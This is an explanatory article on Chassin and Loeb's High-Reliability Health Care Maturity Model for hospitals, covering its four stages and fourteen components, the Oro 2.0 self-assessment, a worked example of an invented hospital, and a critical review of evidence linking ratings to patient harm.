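# Chassin and Loeb's Hospital Safety Maturity Model and Its Use for AI Developers

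## Why Chassin and Loeb proposed stages for hospitals

The High-Reliability Health Care Maturity Model (HRHCM) is a set of tables for rating a hospital's progress toward the safety record of an airline or a nuclear power plant. Mark Chassin and Jerod Loeb published it in *High-Reliability Health Care* (2013), an article in *The Milbank Quarterly*. It is one of many maturity models, which are tables that describe successive stages of an organization's practice so that managers can rate where they stand and choose a next step.

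Chassin and Loeb both worked at the Joint Commission, a non-profit body that sets standards for American health care organizations and inspects them. Chassin, its president, was a physician who had spent twelve years in emergency medicine. According to his official Joint Commission biography, *Mark R. Chassin, M.D., FACP, M.P.P., M.P.H.*, he had also run New York State's health department and sat on the committee that wrote *To Err Is Human*, the report that started the national effort on patient safety. Loeb had led the Commission's work on evaluating quality for more than 19 years. He died on October 9, 2013, less than four weeks after the article appeared, as CSI Today reported.

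At the time, the Joint Commission accredited or certified more than 20,000 organizations. Accreditation is voluntary, but an accredited hospital counts as meeting the requirements of Medicare, the federal insurance program. It must be inspected again at least every 36 months, according to *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Application From The Joint Commission* (2025) from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. Chassin and Loeb therefore knew many hospitals through their employer's inspections. They also had a stake in their conclusions, because the Joint Commission was already developing a questionnaire and improvement tools to go with the model, as its press release *Hospitals Still Far From Being Highly Reliable* (2013) announced.

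Chassin and Loeb complained that almost fourteen years of work since *To Err Is Human* had produced some impressive local results but little overall improvement. Infections acquired in care killed an estimated 99,000 Americans a year, while hospital staff cleaned their hands only about 40 percent of the times they should have. Surgeons operated on the wrong patient or the wrong body part perhaps fifty times a week, a national figure that Chassin and Loeb extrapolated from Minnesota's reports. The estimate of deaths was already old in 2013, since it comes from 2002 data, and it includes deaths merely associated with an infection, according to *Current preventive measures for health-care associated surgical site infections*. Such infections have since become less common. *P-427. Prevalence of Healthcare-Associated Infections* (Chea, Eure and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys in which 4.0 percent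 of hospital patients had one in 2011 and, on preliminary figures, 2.6 percent had one in 2023.

### Five principles, and the average hospital

A high-reliability organization (HRO) does hazardous, complex work for long periods with very few serious accidents. Research on HROs began at Berkeley in the mid-1980s with three operations: the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Karlene Roberts, one of the founders of this research, recounts its history in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. Karl Weick soon joined the group, and in *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe (2007) summarized how HROs work in five principles. Chassin and Loeb compared the ordinary hospital with each principle.

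*Preoccupation with failure* means that people treat any lapse as a symptom of a problem in the system and grow more wary after a long run without accidents. In hospitals, such a run had the opposite effect. Any one surgeon encounters wrong-site surgery so rarely that the staff conclude their defenses are sound and stop watching for the small signs of a coming mistake.

*Reluctance to simplify* is the habit of distrusting a familiar-looking explanation. Weick and Sutcliffe cite the space shuttle Columbia, where NASA's managers treated a burst of debris at launch as close to a known and understood event. Chassin and Loeb's hospital example is the Universal Protocol against wrong-site surgery, which comes from their own employer, the Joint Commission. The protocol has three steps: confirm the patient and the procedure, mark the site, and pause in the operating room to check everything again.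 It had not eliminated wrong-site surgery, in large part because the error can start much earlier, for instance when someone schedules the operation.

The third principle, *sensitivity to operations*, is close attention to the front line, where the earliest signs of trouble appear. Alarm fatigue is an example of how hospitals fall short of it. Pumps, ventilators and heart monitors can sound several hundred alarms per patient per day, and perhaps 85 to 99 percent of them signal no danger. Nurses and doctors respond by turning the volume down, resetting the thresholds to unsafe levels or switching the alarms off. Between 2009 and June 2012, the Joint Commission's voluntary reporting program received 98 reports of alarm-related events, 80 of them fatal.

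*Commitment to resilience* means assuming that errors will still happen and working to catch them early and contain them. That requires people to admit errors and question each other, and many hospital staff had reason not to. In a federal survey covering 1,128 hospitals, half the respondents agreed that staff felt their mistakes were held against them. In an earlier survey about intimidating colleagues, answered mainly by nurses and pharmacists, two-thirds of respondents had tried to settle a doubt about a drug order on their own to avoid contacting the prescriber.

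*Deference to expertise* means that in an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, whatever their rank. In hospitals, physicians and nurses each had a rigid hierarchy, and pharmacists struggled to get either group to listen. Chassin and Loeb also describe how people at the top can assume they would already know about anything important, a mistake the sociologist Ron Westrum named the fallacy of centrality. Pediatricians failed to recognize child abuse until the 1960s partly because each assumed that pediatricians would already have noticed anything so important to children's health.

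This description is convincing, but it is weaker as a measurement, because Chassin and Loeb picked their examples and nobody had scored a sample of hospitals on the five principles. Weick and Sutcliffe list hospital emergency departments among their HROs. Timothy Vogus, a management scholar who trained with both of them, also gives a more mixed assessment in an interview (Vogus, Lee and Mossburg, 2025, *In Conversation with Timothy Vogus about High Reliability Organization (HRO) Principles*). He rates health care teams as fairly good at the last two principles, with trauma teams as his example, and worse at the three that concern anticipation. But Chassin and Loeb were writing about whole hospitals, and a hospital with a good trauma team can still have a ward where nobody answers the alarms.

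### From the gap to the stages

Chassin and Loeb thought that hospitals could not directly copy what HROs do, because HRO routines exist to maintain processes that are already nearly perfect. In hospitals, basic safety processes such as hand cleaning, or the handoff of a patient from one team to the next, failed 40 to 60 percent of the time, so routines designed to catch rare lapses would be of limited use.

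Chassin and Loeb use a thought experiment in which all hospital staff become as alert overnight as those in a high-reliability organization and report every hazard they meet. Reports would come in faster than anyone could act on them, and many of the hazards would remain. Staff would probably then stop reporting, since Chassin and Loeb write elsewhere that people report problems when they see managers fix them and hear back about the result. Alarm fatigue develops in the same way, when staff get more alarms than they can respond to and learn to ignore them.

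In their thought experiment, Chassin and Loeb do not estimate how many reports a fully alert hospital would generate or how many it could handle. They also grant that no culture changes overnight, and argue that if the change has to be gradual, hospitals need to know what the stages are.

The existing literature helped managers judge how far they were from behaving like a high-reliability organization (HRO), but had little on how to get closer. Weick and Sutcliffe offered rating scales, and the psychologist James Reason had a checklist that he and colleagues had adapted for health care. Chassin had complained about this lack of guidance two years earlier in *Chassin, Loeb cite high reliability as 'next stop' of QI journey* (2011), an article for hospital quality managers. "You can't just turn a switch," he said of organizations with low trust, bad leadership and no reports of close calls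 (errors or unsafe conditions that could have caused harm but did not).

The gap goes back to the field's first studies, in which the Berkeley researchers looked at organizations that were already reliable. Roberts concedes that they knew little about these organizations' past, though each had taken many years to become that reliable. Vogus said in 2025 that the field still lacks a clear model for taking an organization from unreliable to highly reliable, and called this "a fundamental failing in the literature."

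Chassin and Loeb described how hospitals actually operate and what an organization close to high reliability would look like, then themselves worked out the steps in between. Their model rates each of fourteen components of a hospital at one of four stages: beginning, developing, advancing or approaching. It has no stage for having achieved high reliability, because they knew of no hospital that had done so.

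This reasoning supports having stages better than it supports these particular stages. If nobody had documented a move from low to high reliability, Chassin and Loeb had no example on which to base their sequence. They had observed different hospitals at different levels on some of the components. Inferring a sequence from those observations requires assuming that the more advanced hospitals once resembled the less advanced ones, and that the rest can improve in the same way.

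Some specialists also questioned the goal of making whole hospitals highly reliable. Yosef Dlugacz, a quality executive at a New York health system, argued in the 2011 article that only closed units with uniform work, such as intensive care, could become highly reliable. Patrice Spath, a consultant, wanted hospitals to choose where to seek high reliability, since the right patient must get the right operation every time but 90 percent accuracy might do for admissions paperwork. Chassin replied that people had once thought it impossible to eliminate central-line infections, which enter the blood through catheters, and that a number of facilities had since gone years without them. This is a fair answer to general pessimism, but not to Dlugacz, who had already allowed that a single unit could bring a single kind of harm to zero.

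### Three domains of change

The fourteen components fall into three groups, or domains: leadership, safety culture and robust process improvement.

Leadership comes first because the other changes depend on it. The board, senior managers, and leading physicians and nurses must all share the goal of zero harm, which means eliminating preventable harm to patients rather than just reducing it. If the board is left out, managers' efforts will lack support. Chassin and Loeb chose this goal because high-reliability organizations are never content with the safety they have. As evidence, they cite the US airline industry, which was already very safe in the 1990s. It averaged 13.9 deaths per million flights from 1990 through 2001 and 1.6 over the following decade, a fall of 88 percent.

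Those figures show that a safe industry can become much safer, but not that a target of zero caused the improvement. Chassin and Loeb themselves relay a different explanation, the training of flight crews. They also did not think zero harm was near. "Harm-free health care does not exist today," Chassin said in the Joint Commission's *Improving Health Care Quality, Safety Defies Simple Solutions* (2013), where he defended it as an aspiration. The idea still spread, and *Chasing Zero Harm in Radiation Oncology* credits Chassin and Loeb's 2013 article with the beginnings of a "Zero Harm Movement" in health care.

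Safety culture is the set of shared habits that bring problems to light before they cause harm. The case for it also draws on aviation. NASA research in the 1970s found that most crashes came from failures of communication among the crew rather than mechanical breakdown. Airlines responded with Crew Resource Management, a training program that many people consider the largest contributor to later safety gains. For hospitals, Chassin and Loeb borrowed a cycle of three habits, trust, report and improve, from Reason and his co-author Alan Hobbs. Staff who trust their colleagues and managers report problems. Managers then fix the problems and tell the people who reported them, which builds trust and leads staff to report the next problem earlier. Discipline also matters, because trust suffers when a hospital punishes honest slips but tolerates reckless conduct by senior people. The Joint Commission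 had required leaders to create a culture of safety since 2009. Many hospitals now surveyed their staff, but few had acted effectively on the answers.

Robust process improvement (RPI) is the Joint Commission's name for three methods used together. Lean removes wasted effort from a process, six sigma makes its failures much rarer, and change management prepares people to accept the new process and keep to it. All three came from industry at large. Chassin and Loeb looked beyond the literature on high-reliability organizations (HROs) because HROs already have sound processes and need tools for maintaining them. Those tools do not help a hospital whose staff clean their hands only half as often as they should. Such a hospital has to find out why. RPI teams measure each cause, such as an empty gel dispenser in one ward or misuse of gloves in another, and address those that account for most of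 the failures.

Chassin and Loeb's institutional interest is most visible in the domain of robust process improvement (RPI). The Joint Commission had used RPI internally since 2008, had trained 35 percent of its workforce in it, and ran a center that applied it with hospitals. Chassin and Loeb knew of no other approach with comparable results, and the results they cite come from that center's own projects.

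### How they built and tested it

A Joint Commission team spent two years creating the framework. Starting in 2010, it worked with academic experts and with executives from commercial aviation, nuclear power, the chemical and petroleum industries and the military. In May 2012, the team hosted a conference where health care executives met people from high-reliability organizations (HROs) in ten industries. It then wrote a first draft based on what it learned at the conference and on published studies of hospital characteristics associated with better safety and quality.

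Two rounds of testing followed. In the first, five senior hospital leaders (chief executives, chief medical officers and chief quality officers) judged the draft's face validity, meaning whether it looked right to them, including whether any element was missing, should be removed or needed a different definition. They also reviewed a questionnaire meant to place a hospital at a stage on each component. In the second round, the leadership teams of seven US hospitals, four to six people each, used the revised questionnaire to rate their own hospitals. Chassin and Loeb then discussed the experience in person with the team leaders, mostly chief executives, and revised the draft and the questionnaire again.

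Such tests can show that hospital leaders understand a framework and find it sensible. Every rating came from the hospital's own leaders, and Chassin and Loeb reported no comparison with frontline staff's answers or with the number of patients harmed. They left the questionnaire's statistical properties to future research, and wrote that it would take further study and practical experience to determine whether the framework was valid and whether it worked.

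## How a hospital is placed on the four stages

A hospital's leaders rate it by comparing what it does with 56 short written descriptions, one for each of the four stages of each of the 14 components. The table paraphrases Chassin and Loeb's 2013 descriptions of the lowest and highest stages.

| Domain | Component | Beginning | Approaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Board | Attends to little beyond regulatory compliance | Commits to zero patient harm in every clinical service |
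| Leadership | Chief executive and management | Attend to little beyond regulatory compliance | Aim for zero harm in all vital clinical processes; some processes are at or near zero |
| Leadership | Physicians | Rarely lead improvement work; few take part | Routinely lead it, accept other clinicians as leaders, take part everywhere |
| Leadership | Quality strategy | Quality is not a central aim | Quality is the top strategic goal |
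| Leadership | Quality measures | Hospital uses only those that outsiders require; they do not affect staff rewards | Staff and public routinely see key measures; staff rewards reflect quality goals |
| Leadership | Information technology | Does little or nothing for improvement | Safely introduced systems help to sustain improvements |
| Safety culture | Trust | Nobody assesses trust or intimidation | Measured trust is high in all clinical areas; staff enforce codes of behavior themselves |
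| Safety culture | Accountability | Blame dominates; discipline is uneven and opaque | All staff act on their responsibility for safety; discipline is fair and open everywhere |
| Safety culture | Identifying unsafe conditions | Staff investigate only adverse events and overlook close calls | Staff routinely report close calls and hazards; managers fix them early and report back |
| Safety culture | Strengthening systems | Little or no effort to find weak defenses | Staff look for weak defenses and repair them in advance |
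| Safety culture | Assessment | No measures of safety culture | Board sees culture measures among its strategic metrics; systematic improvement is under way |
| RPI | Methods | No formal approach to managing quality | Whole organization accepts the RPI tools |
| RPI | Training | Only compliance or quality staff receive it | Mandatory for all staff, as their jobs require |
| RPI | Spread | No commitment to wide use of improvement methods | All improvement work uses RPI; patients help redesign care; promotion requires proficiency |

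Chassin and Loeb included information technology among the leadership components because automation is the best way to preserve a process that already works nearly perfectly, and because careless automation creates new dangers. For instance, if a hospital's infusion pumps follow different rules from its pharmacy software, the confusion can threaten a patient's life.

### From beginning to approaching

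A board at the beginning stage focuses almost entirely on satisfying regulators. At the developing stage, the full board's only involvement is hearing reports from its quality committee. At the advancing stage, it helps set quality goals, approves a plan, and regularly reviews both progress and adverse events, in which care harmed a patient. At the approaching stage, it commits to zero harm in all clinical services. This last step is odd because a board could make the commitment in a single vote, whereas regular reviews take work all year. Chassin and Loeb presumably meant the board to continue the reviews after making the commitment, since they believed that hospitals must pass through the stages, but their description of the approaching stage doesn't mention reviews.

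A hospital at the beginning stage identifies unsafe conditions through root cause analysis, an investigation of why something went wrong, which it does only after adverse events. At the developing stage, a few areas try out close-call reporting, and staff sometimes step in early enough to prevent harm. At the advancing stage, staff in many areas begin to report hazards before anyone is hurt. At the approaching stage, these reports are routine and lead to early repairs, and staff regularly hear the results.

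Starting with pilots fits Chassin and Loeb's worry about managers receiving more reports than they can act on. Only the top stage mentions telling staff the results, which is harder to defend because Chassin and Loeb think this feedback helps build the trust that leads people to report. A hospital that followed the descriptions exactly could extend reporting to many departments before it had any routine for answering the people who reported.

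At the beginning stage, a hospital trains only its compliance staff or quality department in improvement methods. It reaches the developing stage when it recognizes that other staff need training too, even if it hasn't trained any of them yet. At the advancing stage, selected staff are learning RPI and the hospital has a plan to train more. At the approaching stage, training is mandatory for everyone, at a level that suits their job. The Joint Commission had trained only part of its own workforce, so it would probably have been rated as advancing.

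Chassin and Loeb based the four stages on observation, having seen hospitals or health systems with at least a few components at each one. They deliberately left out a fifth stage, which they thought someone might one day label "arriving", because they had no highly reliable hospital to observe. Even Cincinnati Children's Hospital, which they cited as a pioneer, had worked toward high reliability for more than a decade and was still planning to eliminate serious harm by 2015. Ten years after the article, training slides by Dawn Allbee, who led the high-reliability services of a Joint Commission affiliate, still showed four stages (Allbee (2023), *High Reliability Essentials for Healthcare Organizations*).

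Because the top stage is only "approaching" high reliability, a hospital that reached it on all fourteen components would still not count as highly reliable. The descriptions of that stage consist mostly of practices and commitments, and only the one for management mentions a rate of harm that a hospital has achieved.

### Rating a hospital with Oro 2.0

The 2013 article described the stages but did not include a finished questionnaire. The Joint Commission released one, Oro 2.0, in October 2015, after four years of work and a pilot in more than 50 hospitals. Accredited hospitals could use it free of charge, according to the Joint Commission Center for Transforming Healthcare's launch announcement, *Innovative New High Reliability Organizational Assessment Available for Hospital Leadership Teams* (2015).

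An administrator, typically the vice president or director of quality, sets up the assessment. Senior leaders and board members then answer questions and try to agree on where the hospital stands, according to the Joint Commission's *Facts about Oro 2.0 High Reliability Organizational Assessment*. Other staff can read the accompanying library but do not take part in the rating.

The questionnaire uses branching logic, so each answer determines the next question. For example, a team that reported having no close-call program would not need a question about how many departments use it. The software then combines several respondents' answers into one visual report, according to a 2019 review by the VA Evidence Synthesis Program, which assesses research for the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The reviewers add that the tool suits a single hospital rather than a hospital system. A system can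 compare its members' reports but has to collect them itself.

The report gives a stage for each of the fourteen components and identifies the hospital's strengths and areas to improve. It also directs leaders to reading and tools suited to their hospital's stage. These come from a library that held more than 125 items at launch, according to *Joint Commission Unveils Online Resource to Promote High-Reliability Healthcare* (*The Hospitalist*, 2015). The administrator can then draw up an action plan, and the team can repeat the assessment later to see whether any of the stages have changed.

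Within a component, the next step is usually clear because the description of the next stage sets it out. Choosing which component to work on takes more judgment. Chassin and Loeb put the leaders' commitment to zero harm first but do not rank the other components, so a team has to decide for itself whether, for example, weak training or weak reporting is more urgent.

The Joint Commission's affiliates later made this decision part of a workshop. Joint Commission International's *High Reliability Maturity Assessment* describes how facilitators interview key leaders, lead the discussion, analyze the results, help the team set priorities and work with it on an action plan. Joint Commission Resources' *Maturity Assessment and Action Plan* describes the same service, but neither page is dated. A 2026 scoping review, *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and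 staff*, still lists Oro 2.0 among the tools for rating maturity. Hospitals can therefore probably still get Oro 2.0 in 2026, as part of the workshop rather than as the free questionnaire of 2015, but none of these sources confirms this.

### An invented hospital

The following table shows how the leaders of an invented hospital rated all fourteen components. It codes their ratings from 1 (beginning) to 4 (approaching) and lists them in the same order as the table of components above.

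| Domain | Ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 3, 2, 2, 3, 3, 2 | 2.5 |
| Safety culture | 2, 2, 1, 1, 3 | 1.8 |
| RPI | 3, 2, 2 | 2.3 |
| All fourteen components | Total of 31 | 2.2 |

Two of the hospital's components, identifying unsafe conditions and strengthening systems, are still at the beginning stage, although its overall mean of 2.2 suggests a hospital slightly past the developing stage. A hospital with eleven components at developing and three at advancing would have the same total of 31, and so the same mean, with no component at the beginning stage.

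The two low ratings also make some of the better ones less reassuring. This hospital's board is at the advancing stage, so it regularly reviews adverse events. But nobody in the hospital evaluates close calls, so the board hears about a hazard only after it has hurt a patient.

The overall mean also depends on how many components each domain contains. If every component counts equally, leadership has 6 of the 14 components and so 43 percent of the weight, against 36 percent for safety culture and 21 percent for RPI. Chassin and Loeb think the other changes depend on leadership, but that is a reason to treat leadership as a precondition, whereas an average lets a high score in one domain make up for a low score in another. Averaging also treats every step between stages as equally large, which is doubtful because one step in training is recognizing a need and another is making training mandatory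 for everyone.

The 2013 article does not prescribe an overall score. Researchers have computed one to compare hospitals statistically, as Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021) did in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*. The fourteen separate ratings are more useful to a hospital choosing its next step.

In this case, the hospital's ratings point to close calls. The next stage for identifying unsafe conditions is a pilot program for reporting close calls in a few areas. The hospital's rating of 2 for trust means some clinical departments have already adopted codes of behavior. The pilot could start in those departments, where staff may have less reason to fear speaking up. The reports would also help with strengthening systems. A hospital reaches the developing stage of that component when its investigations begin to find the same weaknesses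 in many clinical areas, and more reports would make such patterns easier to see.

### How a rating goes wrong

The most obvious weakness of the assessment is that only leaders answer it. Chassin and Loeb warned that executives tend to take an absence of bad news as good news, when it often means that intimidated staff are keeping quiet. Such executives could sincerely rate their hospital highly for reporting. At the launch of Oro 2.0, Erin DuPree, chief medical officer of the Joint Commission Center for Transforming Healthcare, acknowledged that the quality of an assessment depends on the leaders' humility and honesty. The Joint Commission's inspectors cannot see the results, so leaders have less reason to inflate them, but the inspectors also cannot correct them.

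Some published results fit this concern. *Achieving High Reliability in Health Care*, by Klaus Nether and LuAnn Vis of the Joint Commission in Hospitals Magazine, reports on more than 900 completed assessments worldwide. Most organizations were at one of the two lower stages on nine of the fourteen components, including the board, physicians, trust and everything in RPI. Management was not among the nine, and managers did much of the rating. Identifying unsafe conditions was not among them either, even though trust was, and staff would be expected to report hazards only where they trust their colleagues and managers. Both results could be accurate, but we would also expect them if managers judged themselves generously and did not know what staff left unreported.

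One remedy is to ask more people. The American College of Healthcare Executives, a professional association, has an 18-item questionnaire that also seeks the views of staff, patients and families. The VA Evidence Synthesis Program points out that patients would struggle with many of the items, such as how much meeting time a board spends on safety. But nurses could say whether they have ever heard back about a hazard they reported, so there is a strong case for asking frontline staff, at least about the components of safety culture.

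Leaders can also mistake a written policy for a practice. Suppose a hospital adopts a uniform disciplinary procedure, but its managers still excuse senior surgeons who ignore it. Judged by its policy, the hospital is approaching high reliability in accountability, even though its practice has barely left the beginning stage. Chassin and Loeb's example of a serious policy is the Code of Mutual Respect at Maimonides Medical Center in New York, which includes escalating measures, up to discipline, against people who repeatedly violate it. A rating team could ask when managers last applied such measures, and to whom. Training is easier to check, because a hospital can count how many people have completed it. The mistake is hardest to prevent at the board's top stage, because the description requires only a commitment.

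A hospital may also meet only some of the conditions in a description, since many contain more than one. For quality measures, the advancing stage requires a hospital to begin routine internal reporting, publish its first measures and tie some staff rewards to quality. The invented hospital is rated 3 for this component, but a strict team would rate it 2 if it reports and publishes its measures without tying any staff rewards to quality. That change would lower the leadership mean from 2.5 to 2.3 and the overall mean from 2.2 to 2.1.

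The 2013 article has no rule for such cases. The most natural one is to give a component the highest stage at which the hospital meets every condition, including those of the stages below. This would stop a board from reaching the top stage with a resolution alone. It is also harsh, because a hospital could lose a stage over one minor condition. For example, the advancing stage for the spread of RPI requires a positive financial return as well as use in many areas, so a hospital could improve care in every ward and still be rated developing because the work had not yet paid for itself.

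A team needs to apply its chosen rule consistently. If a lenient team rates a hospital one year and a strict team the next, the hospital will seem to have declined when only the reading of the descriptions has changed. Differences between hospitals are even harder to interpret, and the Joint Commission states in its fact sheet that Oro 2.0 is not a tool for benchmarking, or comparing one hospital with others.

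Two leaders rating the same board may have different versions of the central goal in mind. Chassin and Loeb wrote about zero harm to patients, whereas Allbee's slides extend the goal to staff and visitors and list "zero lost revenue" among its meanings. A board that commits to the broader version has promised something different from what the 2013 description requires.

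## Whether a higher stage means safer patients

A hospital's ratings are a guide to safety only if the fourteen components cover what matters, the ratings separate stronger hospitals from weaker ones, and hospitals with higher ratings do less harm. Chassin and Loeb left all three conditions for later research to test. There is now fairly good evidence on the first, little on the second, and even less on the third, where it comes mainly from one study of 25 hospitals.

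### What the components leave out

In *Applying the high reliability health care maturity model to assess hospital performance*, Sullivan, Rivard and Shin (2016) reanalyzed interviews with 138 employees of six Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. The interviewees all knew patient safety well, and included executives, safety managers and infection control nurses. The interviews came from an earlier project on a different tool, so the interviewers had no reason to steer people toward the model, but twelve of the model's fourteen components still came up.

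Two themes that came up are missing from the model: teamwork, and tools for learning and improvement that deal with whole systems. The omission of teamwork is surprising because Chassin and Loeb's case for safety culture drew on flight crew training. A hospital could reach the top stage on every component without training its surgeons and nurses as a team. The VA Evidence Synthesis Program suggested borrowing the American College of Healthcare Executives' questionnaire item on whether an organization has formal training and defined processes for teamwork.

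This is decent evidence that the model covers what safety specialists talk about. It can't show that each component affects safety, and specialists may have learned their vocabulary from the same literature as Chassin and Loeb did.

### Whether the ratings separate hospitals

Randall, Slovensky and Weech-Maldonado (2019), in *Self-reported adherence to high reliability practices*, used a questionnaire based on the model to survey 46 children's hospitals in Solutions for Patient Safety, a network that works to eliminate harm to patients. The answers within each domain were fairly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.72 to 0.87. This statistic measures how closely the answers to related questions rise and fall together, and researchers usually accept anything above 0.7. Consistent answers can still be inaccurate, because leaders who overrate their hospital on every question also answer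 consistently.

Accounts of the ratings conflict. Vogus, Lee and Mossburg (2025), in *High Reliability Organization (HRO) Principles and Patient Safety*, write that 80 percent of the hospitals reported "approaching" high reliability and none was at the beginning stage. The VA Evidence Synthesis Program writes that the average scores resembled a bell curve across the four stages.

Randall and colleagues published scores for 25 of these hospitals in 2021. On a scale from 14 to 56, the hospitals averaged 43.2, with a standard deviation of 6.5, a minimum of 28 and a maximum of 53. The average score per component was therefore 3.1, or "advancing", and no hospital was at the top stage on every component. If an overall rating of "approaching" required an average of at least 3.5, or 49 points, at most 14 of the 25 hospitals could have reached it, given this mean and standard deviation. Even if every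 other hospital in the survey had reached it, the total would have been below 80 percent. The 80 percent figure must therefore use a lower cut-off or a looser sense of "approaching". It does not mean that four-fifths of the hospitals were at the top stage on most components.

The ratings vary, but these hospitals had already joined a safety network, and nobody checked whether a hospital at 50 points had different practices from one at 40. The ratings may also have been somewhat lenient. Vogus and colleagues write that few hospitals reported safety as a top priority for their chief executive, who more often acknowledged it as a priority and delegated the responsibility.

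The VA Evidence Synthesis Program called the model's assessment the most rigorously developed and validated tool of its kind, but Randall and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it had not been validated as a measure of high reliability. Both can be right, because the VA program compared it with five other tools, some of which had not been validated at all.

### Ratings and harm in 25 children's hospitals

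As far as Randall and colleagues knew, their 2021 study was the first to compare ratings on the model with harm to patients. They began with 49 hospitals that had answered the survey, then dropped 16 for missing data and 8 that reported as part of a larger hospital system, which left 25. For each hospital, they added up eight kinds of harm between September 2014 and August 2015, including bloodstream infections from central lines, serious pressure ulcers, adverse drug events and falls with injury.

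They then sorted the hospitals into four groups by total harm and estimated how the odds of being in a worse group changed with each additional point on the model. One point means one component is one stage higher. They adjusted the estimates for the number of beds, nursing and physician staffing, and whether the hospital employed its physicians.

| Score | Possible range | Average | Odds ratio per point (95% confidence interval) |
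|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 6–24 | 19.0 | 0.97 (0.70–1.33) |
| Safety culture | 5–20 | 15.1 | 0.63 (0.42–0.95) |
| RPI | 3–12 | 8.9 | 0.75 (0.41–1.28) |
| All fourteen components | 14–56 | 43.2 | 0.91 (0.78–1.05) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that higher-rated hospitals had less harm. Only safety culture has a confidence interval entirely below 1. A hospital with an even chance of being in the worse half for harm would have about a 39 percent chance if its safety culture rating were one point higher, with a confidence interval of 30 to 49 percent.

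That would be a large benefit for one step on one component, and there are reasons to doubt it. Randall and colleagues ran four such tests, and the result for safety culture (p = 0.03) would not be significant after the usual correction for multiple tests. Each estimate used six variables on only 25 hospitals. None of those variables measured how sick the patients were, and more nursing hours per patient went with more harm, probably because sicker patients need more nurses and also have more complications. Causation could also run the other way, since leaders who know that their infection rates are low may rate their culture more highly.

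The other three results are just as inconclusive. The interval for RPI includes both a harmful effect and a benefit larger than the one estimated for safety culture, so the study gives no good reason to work on culture instead of RPI. Hospitals also looked for harm in different ways, and those that searched actively would have found more. If those hospitals also had the best culture, the study understated the benefit of a better culture.

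Research on hospital nursing units gives some independent support for the importance of culture. Vogus and colleagues cite a study in which units one point higher on a seven-point scale of high-reliability practices had 25 percent fewer medication errors and 37 percent fewer falls. But that study, which Vogus co-wrote, used a survey of nurses about their own units, whereas leaders use the model to assess a whole hospital.

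### Programs that reduced serious harm

In 2019, the VA Evidence Synthesis Program reviewed large programs in which hospitals adopted the ideas of high-reliability organizations. The four most comprehensive programs all reported fewer serious safety events, which are departures from the standard of care that reach a patient and cause more than minor, temporary harm. The rate fell 55 percent in two years at a group of eight Ohio children's hospitals, 83 percent in two years at Nationwide Children's Hospital, 67 percent in four years at Cincinnati Children's, and 100 percent in nine years at Genesis Health System.

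None of these programs had a concurrent control group, so the hospitals might have improved anyway, for instance because they introduced electronic records in the same years. The events are also rare, so an unusually bad starting year could account for part of a later fall. Three of the four programs started from about one event per 10,000 patient days, or around ten a year for a hospital with 100,000 patient days. The four results are not fully independent either, since Nationwide and Cincinnati are themselves Ohio children's hospitals. The reviewers saw signs that harm fell further the longer a program ran, but it fell further at Nationwide in two years than at Cincinnati in four.

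Even if the programs did cause the improvement, this is little evidence that a higher stage in the model means safer patients. All four programs used the same consulting firm, Healthcare Performance Improvement. Only one named a published framework as its guide, and that framework came from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, not from Chassin and Loeb. The programs do overlap with the model, for example in training leaders and sharing close calls.

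Cincinnati's staff surveys fit the model less well. Staff reported better learning and more feedback about errors, but they reported no drop in punishment for mistakes and rated communication as less open than before. Serious harm apparently fell by two-thirds without much progress on trust, which Chassin and Loeb treat as the start of the cycle.

These programs were also expensive. Between 2007 and 2012, Nationwide increased its quality improvement staff from 8 to 33 and their budget from $690,000 to $3.3 million. Some of the benefit may have come from having four times as many people working on quality.

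The results that Chassin and Loeb give for RPI are also before-and-after comparisons. In the Joint Commission's hand hygiene project, hand cleaning by staff rose from 47.5 to 81 percent of the times it was needed. This is good evidence that hospitals can fix a basic process by finding out why it fails, but it isn't evidence about the stages, because a hospital could run such a project whatever its ratings for trust or its board. A full test would also count infections, which clean hands are meant to prevent.

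### The VA's national program

The VA has come closest to a controlled test. *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (2022) describes its pilot at the Truman VA Medical Center in Missouri from 2016 through 2018, which included daily walk-arounds by leaders, team training and yearly simulations. Safety culture improved more at Truman than in the VA as a whole. Reports of less serious events rose from 241 to 382 per 10,000 patients, according to *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, the 2026 scoping review. The rate of serious safety events did not change relative to the rest of the VA. Death and complication rates improved immediately, so the improvement is hard to attribute to a change of culture, which should take years.

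In February 2019 the VA began a national program with 18 lead facilities and Oro 2.0 as one of its resources. *Implementation of a high-reliability organization framework* (Sawyer, Thiyarajan and Essen, 2024) compared the lead facilities with 121 others over the program's first years, and the 2026 review gives the results. Staff at the lead facilities reported larger gains in the fair treatment of people who make mistakes and in openness about errors. The gain in teamwork was only slightly larger (4.87 points against 4.41), and trust showed no significant difference. The lead facilities also reported more safety events. Adverse events rose slightly at the lead facilities and fell at the others, while serious safety events showed no significant difference.

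This comparison deserves more weight than the results of the earlier programs because it had a control group, although not an ideal one. The VA chose lead facilities that already performed well on safety, so they may have had less room to improve. In the VA's studies, a serious event means death or permanent injury, which is rare enough that a real improvement could go unnoticed for years. According to the 2026 review, adverse events may have risen because staff became more willing to report them. That is plausible, but the same explanation could be used to excuse any program under which reported harm went up. Testing it requires measures that don't depend on staff reports, such as laboratory-confirmed infections.

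Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the impact of high reliability organization implementation on patient handling injury*, studied 124 VA facilities after the program had reached all of them. The study measured injuries to staff who lift and move patients, so it matters mainly for the broader version of zero harm, which includes staff, and is not direct evidence about patient safety. Facilities that started in 2019 scored slightly higher (3.83) than those that started in 2021 or 2022 (3.75) on a five-point measure of how far staff had taken up the program. Neither more time in the program nor a higher score was associated with fewer injuries.

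The same group of researchers led the 2026 scoping review, which covers eleven studies and concludes that these programs improve patient safety. They did not grade the quality of the studies, and they describe the results for serious safety events as mixed. That is a little generous, because in their discussion they count the Truman pilot among the studies in which serious events fell, while their table shows no change. They favor studies that follow the same hospitals over time, such as one of 32 children's hospitals where the rate of serious events fell by 32 percent in three years, but that study had no comparison group either. Only one of the eleven studies, by Randall and colleagues in 2021, measured hospitals by the model's stages.

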